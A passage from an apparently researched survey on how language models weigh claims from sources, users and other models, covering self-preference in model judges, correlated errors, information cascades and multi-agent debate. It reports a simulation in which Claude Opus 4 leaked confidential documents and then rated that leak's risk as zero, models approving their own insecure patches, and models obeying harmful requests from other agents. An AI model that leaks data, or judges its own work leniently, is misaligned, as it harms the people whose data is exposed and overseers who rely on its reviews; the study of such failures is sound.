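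Kumar and Chopra compared this note with one in which the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The source's note influenced most models more than the user's did, though OLMo-2, an open model, responded similarly to both. The user's note was also less definite, which may explain part of the difference. Shapira and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools more often than those from users.

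Ravikiran and Vohra, however, cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which models gave too much weight to information from the user when it conflicted with retrieved documents. Those documents may not have been labeled as verified. So a retrieved text may have less influence than a user by default, but more once it has an official-sounding label.

### Separate directions for sources and users

If deference to a source and agreement with a user have the same internal cause, training that reduces one should also reduce the other. Kumar and Chopra looked for the causes in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each part of a text as a model processes it. They averaged the activations for prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer and subtracted the average for prompts without an endorsement. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that becomes stronger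 when a source endorses an answer. They calculated a second direction for user endorsements in the same way.

To test whether a direction affects the answer, they removed it from the model's activations. If h is an activation and v̂ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − α(h · v̂)v̂.

The product h · v̂ measures how strongly the pattern is present, and α sets how much of it the formula removes. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0), then h · v̂ = 3. With α = 1, the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), so the pattern is gone and the rest is unchanged.

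The table shows, in percentage points, how much removing each direction (α = 1) changed the rate at which three open models gave the endorsed wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Endorsement by source | Endorsement by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
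| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction barely reduced deference to sources in any of the three models. Removing the source direction left most agreement with users intact in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, but in OLMo-3.1 it reduced that agreement about as much as removing the user direction did. As a control, the researchers removed a direction associated with the model's general role as an assistant, which had little effect in these three models.

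The two directions are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.90 and 0.99. Removing one direction still leaves part of the other, about 31% of its length at a similarity of 0.95. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, and that a small remaining part represents who made it. They call this an interpretation because their experiments didn't isolate the shared part.

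A second test changed the activations associated with the speaker without changing the text. The prompts introduced the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user and then quoted the same claim, so one speaker didn't sound definite while the other sounded only "pretty sure". The researchers calculated the difference between the two speakers' activations, after removing what they had in common. When they shifted the activations for a source toward those for a user, 55 to 61% of the gap in deference disappeared. The opposite shift made the models more likely to follow the user.

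The method didn't work on every model. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction, so the result can't show that this deference has a separate cause. In Gemma 4, a related direction for general endorsement didn't reliably affect the answers, although the model did follow wrong sources. The researchers couldn't test GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 or Gemini 3.1 Pro this way because their developers don't give outsiders access to the activations.

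Removing the general endorsement direction also reduced errors on new questions. On trivia, the share of wrong answers that followed a source fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, and by 16 to 30 percentage points in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models. Accuracy didn't measurably decline on two tests of general ability, but the tests were too small to rule out a loss of several points. The larger limitation is that the study didn't test whether the models could still benefit from correct sources, since a model that ignored all sources would also follow fewer wrong ones. The results support testing deference to users and to sources separately, but they don't yet provide a usable remedy.

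### Believing a claim and obeying a request

An upstream message can contain both claims and requests. "The city has 40,000 paid rides a day" is a claim, and "use this figure and don't check it" is a request. Kumar and Chopra point out that developers train models to rank instructions from different parties, but this ranking doesn't settle whether a statement in a tool result is true. A model could therefore ignore a document's orders and still accept the document's false description of the task.

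The two kinds of trust, belief and obedience, can also depend on the source in different ways. The experiments on source labels measure belief. A 2025 security study tested obedience and found that some models carried out harmful requests from other agents that they had refused when users made them. This doesn't imply that the same models would also find another agent's factual claims more convincing than a user's.

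Developers' published rules are more specific about whose instructions a model should follow than about whose claims it should believe. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands. It should treat instructions from other AI agents the same way, unless the agent is a user or operator in the conversation. If an agent without the authority to approve an action reports that someone has approved it, Claude should treat this as a report, not as the approval itself. By default, OpenAI's Model Spec also gives instructions in tool outputs and quoted text no authority.

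On factual claims, the constitution mostly calls for good judgment, such as trusting an established programming tool more than an unreliable website. This is sensible but gives little guidance for a handoff in which the upstream model is usually reliable but the particular claim is a guess. In the free-bus example, the writing call would not have broken any rule about authority, because the analysis report contained a number rather than an instruction.

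None of these experiments compares real messages from people with real messages from models in a working pipeline. Bajaj and Tiganj, Ravikiran and Vohra, and Kumar and Chopra invented both the answers and the sources. Gong and colleagues used real messages from models, but none from people. Real messages would differ in more than their labels, because people and models make different kinds of mistakes and may differ in how much they write and how openly they express doubt. A model might therefore treat a person's message differently from another model's even if neither had a label, and a test that changes only the label can't measure this.

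## How models judge their own output and that of similar models

In many pipelines, the same model writes a message and checks it. Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline used one model in all four roles, so the model was reviewing its own mistakes. When an agent reviews its work within one conversation, the work also appears in its context as its own earlier turn rather than as a document from someone else.

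Such a checker could approve a bad message for several reasons. It might rate the text higher because the context presents the text as the checker's own. It might prefer text that resembles what it would write, even if nothing indicates the author. Or it might have no preference and make the same mistake again. Suppose the analysis call in the free-bus pipeline assumes 300 service days a year, but the buses run every day. A second call to the same model may also assume 300 days, and it would then miss the error no matter who wrote the report.

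A model may favor its own output for several reasons, and each needs a separate test. Researchers measure the effect of presentation by showing the model the same text twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. They detect a preference for familiar text by hiding the author and comparing the model's ratings of its own text with its ratings of equally good text by others. They find shared errors by having the model solve the problem again without seeing the earlier answer. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiding the author won't correct a mistake that the model would make again.

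### Text labeled as the model's own

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. The same models had assembled each set by choosing 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200, so the sets didn't reveal any model's writing style. The researchers paired sets that a judge had rated about equally without a label. They then showed the judge each set once labeled as its own selection and once labeled as another language model's.

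The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average compared with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favored sets with the "own" label. Six of them rated "own" sets higher and "other" sets lower than they did without labels. When the models rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the effect on the overall score was only about 0.2 points, and the "own" label slightly lowered the ratings for feasibility.

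The effect also seems to be small when an answer can be right or wrong. Satla and Nagaraj found that, averaged over 40 model versions, models rated an answer's reliability 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own than when it was attributed to another model. Roughly half of this gap came from lower ratings for answers attributed to another model, and the rest from higher ratings for "own" answers.

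The main test of whether models correct wrong answers couldn't have shown a difference between the two labels, because every model corrected every wrong answer under both. Another test used 60 public reasoning questions, on which models did make mistakes. After a wrong suggestion, the final accuracy of 18 versions differed by 0.11 percentage points between the labels, with a 95% interval from −1.25 to +1.45.

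In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics. Three agreed less when the prompt said they had written the statement, while OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more.

In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner read two statements by Grok 2 supporting Taiwan's independence. It gave them 50% agreement without a label and 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author, explaining that the position contradicts the One-China policy. The label apparently changed which views the model accepted, since it now had to treat them as its own. These ratings measure agreement with opinions, so they are weak evidence on whether a label makes a model overlook errors.

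### Text in the model's own turn

A conversation can also show who wrote something without stating it, because each message belongs to either the user or the assistant. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking a model to rate its own work. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user message in a fresh context. In the previous-turn version, it appeared as the assistant's last message, and the user asked for a rating in the next one. In the same-turn version, the model produced the work and the rating in a single response.

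On one task, models fixed software bugs and then rated whether their patches were correct. The researchers ran the patches against real tests and calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. It was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

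The bias also affected judgments of risk. The researchers added comments to the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had leaked the documents itself earlier. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

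Satla and Nagaraj varied only the stated author, so their results need not contradict these. Khullar and colleagues also found that the stated author mattered little. In a fresh context, average scores for the same insecure patch typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

Placing text in the assistant's turn doesn't explain the bias by itself either. When a patch came from another source, placing it there left the AUROC at 0.99. When the researchers did the same with essays the models hadn't written, seven of ten models became harsher on average and three became more lenient. The bias is therefore strongest when the text is in the model's own turn and the model wrote it. Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognize their own work. The pattern also resembles the snowballing that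 Zhang and colleagues observed within a single output.

A developer who tests a checker on a fixed collection of other models' patches would see the 0.99 and miss the problem. Shared errors can't explain the bias on this task, because in a fresh context the same model separated its own good and bad patches almost perfectly. That ability may be unusual, since Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents were barely better than chance at recognizing correct code.

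### Preference for familiar text

Early work on language models as judges reported that they rated their own answers higher than others'. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked this preference to self-recognition, finding that the better a model could recognize its own news summaries, the more it favored them. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed instead that judges prefer text they find predictable, as their own usually is. Under either explanation, removing the author's name wouldn't be enough to make a judge neutral.

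But a model might rate its own answers higher because they are better. Even when they are worse, it may choose them because it can't tell good answers from bad ones on a hard question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for both possibilities in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference bias, a tendency to rate one's own output higher than equally good output from elsewhere.

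On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it voted for another model's wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often than for another model's. Using votes for another model's wrong answer as a control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons from several earlier experiments.

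The effect reversed in a repetition of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. Each difference is based on 59 to 173 summaries, and another model decided which summaries were inferior.

The bias that remained on MMLU was generally larger in bigger models. A judge might show this bias only because it still rates its original answer as correct. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues also compared the judge's wrong answers only with other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. The results were similar but less precise, so the judge's agreement with the conclusion probably doesn't explain all of the remaining bias.

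The story-element experiment supports the same conclusion. Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own sets higher on average than other models' sets. When Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of each model's sets and for how high each judge tended to score, a gap of 0.18 points remained across all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 points after they also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. However, the sets contained no text by the models, so the experiment can't rule out a preference for a familiar writing style.

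Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, subtracts the rank that a model gives its own answer from the average rank that outside judges give it. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is 2. The answer's quality can't cause this difference, because every judge ranks the same answer. But a model that makes the same medical error when answering and judging would also rank its own answer too high, even if it had no preference for its own writing.

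### Errors that the author and checker share

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

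Random choice is a low baseline for comparison, because some wrong options would tempt any reader. But models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often than other models did. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A checker catches fewer errors when it tends to make the same ones as the model it checks. Suppose one model gives 100 wrong answers. A second model solves the same questions, gets 50 of them wrong, and accepts every answer that matches its own. If the two models' wrong answers match a third of the time, the second model accepts about 17 of the first model's errors. If they match 60% of the time, it accepts 30.

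When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the true ones, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favored models from their own family. Errors shared by the judge and the model it grades could produce some of that pattern even if the judge had no preference for familiar text.

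The clearest evidence on shared errors comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each answering model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78 to 93% of its own.

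When the models answered the questions again without seeing their wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. So even hiding both the author and the answer didn't make the check independent. In a separate test, the model used its own verdict as feedback for its next attempt, over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the checker had approved them. Only 1.5 to 5.9% were corrected.

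Asking a narrower question worked better. When a model's new answer differed from the one it had accepted, the researchers turned the disagreement into a single question about the image, such as whether a feature is on the left or the right. The same model answered this question in a fresh call, without seeing either earlier answer, and a fixed rule determined which one its observation supported. This check overturned 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones. Because the model was the same throughout, some of its errors came from how it approached the question rather than from an inability to see the relevant detail.

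### When a fresh context or a different model helps

A fresh context is the easier remedy, and the patch experiment suggests that it works when a model could recognize its errors but judges its own earlier turn too leniently. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this remedy more broadly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted 150 errors in them. The same model reviewed each text, either in the original conversation or in a fresh one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

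A single review scored 28.6% in a fresh context and 27.1% in the original conversation, which isn't a significant difference. A second review in the same conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh review. An earlier version of the study also reported that the fresh review clearly beat a single review in the original conversation, but that result disappeared after Song averaged all runs and excluded one with unreliable records. The errors were planted and didn't come from the model's own reasoning, which may be why a fresh context helped less than it did with models' own patches.

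If a checker would repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the answer, a different model is a better choice. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They defined the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus that of all the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from another model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

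Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving one.

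The other model also has to be capable enough. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revise each solution a reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 85% | 35% | 58% |
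| GPT-OSS-20B | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Llama could solve almost none of the problems itself, and its reviews didn't change any final answers. Gemini was much too harsh on its own solutions, so models aren't always lenient when they check their own work. Its 18 wrong rejections did little damage because it ignored 15 of them when revising. The difference between final accuracy after Gemini's reviews and after GPT-OSS's reviews could be due to chance.

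Two reviewers together may find more errors than either alone. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which uses the same 150 planted errors, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of them, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from the difference between the models. Claude scored higher on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials, though Song didn't test these differences for significance.

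Developers can test which remedy their pipeline needs by collecting errors its models have made. If the model that made the errors catches them in a fresh context, the pipeline doesn't need a different model as its checker. If it accepts them there too, a capable model from another family is worth trying. If that model makes the same mistakes, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest is common among accurate models, the checker needs evidence that the original model didn't have, such as the reference figures in Singh and Pawar's gates.

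## How several models come to agree on a wrong answer

A developer who doesn't trust a single checker can ask several models the same question and use the answer most of them give. Agreement is good evidence when the models reach their answers separately. If they have read each other's answers, or all started from the same wrong message, ten matching answers may be no stronger evidence than one or two. In the free-bus example, three analysis calls that read the guess of 40,000 rides would all report $24 million, but their agreement would be no evidence about the real number of passengers.

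### How sensible agents can copy a mistake

Two economic models from 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, explain how people can follow each other into an error even if everyone reasons well. The second describes an informational cascade, in which a person's best choice after seeing what others did is to do the same, whatever their own information suggests.

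Suppose agents answer a yes/no question one after another, and both answers are equally likely to be right at the start. Each agent has an independent private signal, such as a document that only it has read, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each agent sees the earlier answers but not the signals behind them, and follows its own signal when the evidence is balanced.

The first agent gives the answer its signal supports. The second does too, because a signal against the first answer only balances the evidence. Later agents can therefore infer both signals from the first two answers. If both answers are "yes", the third agent has two signals for "yes" and at most one for "no", so it answers "yes" even if its own signal points to "no". Later agents can't infer its signal from its answer, so the fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and it and every agent after it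 also answer "yes".

Two signals are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. After a split, the evidence is balanced and the next two agents start afresh. A cascade begins as soon as one of these pairs agrees, and the chance that it begins with a wrong pair is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.155, or 15.5%.

Adding agents to the line doesn't lower this figure. If the agents answer separately, a majority of nine is wrong only about 10% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 2%. In a cascade, the group never learns the later agents' signals, so Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) write in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that cascades can block learning completely.

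The agents in the cascade still act sensibly, since each would be wrong 30% of the time alone. The danger is greater for a reader who counts their answers. Nine independent signals for "yes" would give odds of about 2,000 to 1 in its favor (7/3 to the ninth power), but nine matching answers from a cascade contain only two signals' worth of evidence, or odds of about 5.4 to 1. A 90% reliable document supporting "no" gives stronger odds, 9 to 1, so an agent that has one should answer "no" even after nine answers of "yes".

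### Where language models depart from the theory

Models usually pass on reasons as well as answers. If every agent in the line also passed on its document, later agents could weigh all the signals and a cascade would not have to form, so a group of models could do better than the theory predicts.

Kim and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated, which weakens a majority vote even among models that never communicate. Suppose the same 20% of questions mislead every model, and each model is right 10% of the time on those questions and 85% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A majority of nine such models is wrong on about 20% of all questions, because it fails on nearly every misleading one. That is twice the error rate of a majority of nine equally accurate models whose errors are independent.

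The theory also assumes that agents weigh what they read correctly. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested this mostly with GPT-4o mini. They measured the model's confidence in an answer by the probability it gave that answer, then told it that another agent preferred a particular answer. The model switched to that answer on 48% of questions when it was the model's second choice, and on 29% when it was the last choice. As a sensible reader would, the model switched most often when it had little confidence in its own answer and relatively high confidence in the other one.

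Other behavior is harder to justify. The model switched more often when the prompt listed the agents who disagreed with it before those who agreed, although the order added no information. When the prompt gave only the number of agents behind each answer, the model mostly kept its answer if more agents agreed than disagreed. When the prompt included their reasons, it switched more often and the numbers mattered less. Including reasons can therefore make the model less likely to follow a majority, but it can also let a persuasive minority change the model's answer.

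### What happens in a debate

In multi-agent debate, introduced by Du and colleagues, models all answer at the same time, rather than one after another, and then revise. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) explains that each model receives the question, its own last response and the last responses of all the others, including their reasoning, when it revises. If the responses are too long, another call summarizes them. The group's final answer is the one that most models give after the last round. In some versions, a judge model instead reads the debate and picks an answer, or the model that speaks last decides.

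A debate doesn't begin with the cascade described above, because the models write their first answers without seeing each other's. If they are equally reliable and have independent signals, they could adopt the most common first answer and be exactly as accurate as a vote. The right comparison for a debate is therefore a vote among models that haven't communicated. The vote alone may explain why a debate beats a single model, and a debate that does worse than the first vote has lost information the group already had.

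### Debate compared with a vote

Wynn and colleagues made this comparison with ten different groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, debate hurt seven groups and helped three. The worst result was for the group of one Llama and two Mistral models, whose accuracy fell from 40% to 28%. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, debate helped six groups and hurt four. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the losses on CommonsenseQA are too consistent to all be due to chance.

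The models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model shared it. An instruction to maximize correctness didn't help. But following the majority can't explain most of the damage to the final vote. If two of three models start out right and everyone follows the majority, the vote stays right. It becomes wrong only if at least one model leaves the correct majority, presumably because it found an argument for a wrong answer convincing. The remaining losses can come from questions on which all three models initially gave different answers.

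In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether models benefit from reading each other's answers and reasoning. They formed teams of ten copies of a small model. Each copy answered a problem and revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer counted as the team's. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text has the same effect. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics. The table shows the teams' accuracy in percent.

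| Model | Problems | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate was less accurate than self-correction in every row, though the differences for Llama weren't statistically significant. It also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90% of the Qwen copies on a team agreed after debate, compared with 82% after self-correction, but the debating teams were right less often. A developer who judged reliability by agreement would have chosen the less accurate procedure.

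Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of this on sycophancy, because the copies adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show that the copies were too agreeable, since equally reliable agents should often adopt the most common answer. The researchers also point out that when a team voted for a wrong answer, at least one copy had often given the right one. For Ministral on MMLU-Hard, at least one copy was right on 81% of problems, 19 points more than the team's accuracy. But ten random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time. GSM-Hard provides better evidence that teams lost correct answers, because a random guess at a large number is almost never right. There, at least one copy was right on 53% of problems, while the team's accuracy was 20.7%.

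A little arithmetic explains why the same procedure can help one group and hurt another. Let *a* be the share of models that are right before a round, *r* the chance that a wrong model corrects itself, and *v* the chance that a right model abandons its answer. The round changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − av,

which is positive only if *a* is below r / (r + v). On GSM-Hard, Qwen corrected 18.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.9% of its right ones, so at those rates debate raises the accuracy of any group whose members are right less than 73% of the time. Ministral corrected 10.7% and abandoned 70%, so debate would help only if fewer than about 13% of its answers were right. A group that is already 90% accurate benefits only if its members are nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Even where debate does help, as it did with Qwen, self-correction may still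 help more.

### Agreeable debaters and judges

Debaters might give up correct answers because they are too inclined to agree. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in groups of two or three copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with and without a judge. GPT-5 mini rated each debater's sycophancy, meaning how far it echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Across the paper's settings on CommonsenseQA, this rating correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. The correlation is partly built in, because the rating instructions list changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy.

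Their second experiment is better evidence of a causal effect. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker", who is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who puts harmony first, and tried all combinations. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best and worst combinations of one Llama and one Qwen differed by 5.9 percentage points. The worst groups usually consisted of very agreeable debaters. The best groups often mixed the two attitudes, but some of their apparent gain is luck, because they were picked as the best of 81 combinations. For two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, so the prompts had limited influence there.

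A judge seemed to help two-model debates. With two Qwen debaters, it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 71.1% on MMLU Pro and from 83.6% to 86.7% on CommonsenseQA. Yao and colleagues also measured "disagreement collapse", the share of debates that began with one model right and another wrong but didn't end in agreement on the right answer. For the Qwen pair on CommonsenseQA, a judge cut this from 82% to 41%. Much of the drop comes from the definition, because without a judge, a lasting disagreement also counts as a collapse, while a judge always has to choose. The 41% failure rate is only slightly better than the 50% expected from picking between the two original answers at random.

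Telling judges to be more or less agreeable barely changed the results. Judges that echoed the debaters tended to choose wrong answers more often, but the correlation was weaker than for debaters (0.64). A judge with no evidence beyond the debate may be unable to tell which side is right, even when told to be independent.

### Whether wrong groups are more persuasive than right ones

If wrong answers spread more easily than right ones, discussion will lower a group's accuracy even when half its answers start out right. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested this with four small open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, read six invented answers given without reasons, and then answered again. In the mixed condition, three of the six answers were right and the other three each named a different wrong option. In the other conditions,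 all six were right or all six named the same wrong option. The table gives results as percentages of the answers that were originally right or originally wrong.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed group | Right answers abandoned: all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed group | Wrong answers corrected: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
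| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

A unanimous wrong group increased the harm by 47 percentage points compared with the mixed group, while a unanimous right group increased the benefit by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They acknowledge that questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that a bare answer may be enough to create doubt but not to explain a solution.

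The choice of baseline also makes the gap look larger. The right answer already had the most votes in the mixed group, so a unanimous right group only increased its lead, while a unanimous wrong group reversed it. This is clearest for Qwen, which followed unanimous groups almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, and whose apparent asymmetry comes entirely from the mixed condition. The other three models did follow wrong groups more often than right ones, by 13 to 21 points, though the difference in difficulty may explain some of that.

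The number of agents with a definite answer mattered more than their titles. Giving one member of the mixed group a title such as "team leader" raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. When all six agents said only that they were unsure, models still changed 25% of their answers, so some of the switching comes from being asked again.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

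Even a group of models that reaches a defensible conclusion may lose the facts it needed to judge the matter. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked facts through group discussions of 710 moral disputes and 1,044 news topics. They used GPT-5 to split the background of each case into short factual statements and mark those that could change a reader's judgment. Each model in a group received some of the facts and an initial position for or against. After each of three rounds, they checked which facts still appeared in at least one model's response.

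Before the discussion, the models could state nearly all the facts. In fully connected groups, where each model reads all the others, GPT-4.1 had lost 68% of the important facts about news topics by the third round. It lost only 19% over three rounds without any exchange, so rewriting alone doesn't explain most of the loss. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 35% and 28% in the same fully connected arrangement. Meanwhile, the models' positions became more alike.

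These figures count only the facts in the last response. A missing fact may still be in the model's context, where the model could use it, but a later call often receives only that final response. The facts that remained were also more general than those that disappeared, and GPT-5 judged that they supported a misleading picture of the case 58% of the time for news topics and 65% for moral disputes. As in the rewriting experiments, each remaining statement can be true even though the condition or exception that made sense of it is missing.

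Wan and colleagues also tested groups on simpler moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19% of these wrong. Lost facts may have caused some of these errors, but the positions the researchers assigned at the start may have too. In 59 to 76% of cases in the main experiment, depending on the model and arrangement, the majority's final position matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Copies of a model can therefore discuss a case and mostly return to the view the model already held.

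Telling the models to be stubborn kept them disagreeing but did not stop them from losing facts. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a group of different GPT versions. The improvement may come from including models that lose fewer facts rather than from mixing models, because groups made up of only one of the three models kept almost as many on average (56% in fully connected groups).

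### False information in a cooperative group

In most of these experiments, wrong answers came from the models' own mistakes or from invented participants. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which nobody intends to deceive but some members have read something false. They set up three copies of the same model and gave a passage supporting a wrong answer to none, one, two or all of them. The copies then debated for up to five turns. As a control, they had three copies answer separately and vote, with the same number misinformed. The tasks covered common sense, moral judgment and multi-step factual questions.

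A false passage about the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually lowered it by no more than 6. When one of three copies was misinformed, debate never significantly beat a vote on their separate answers, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. Debates with one misinformed copy can look robust because the other two outvote it, which they could also do without debating.

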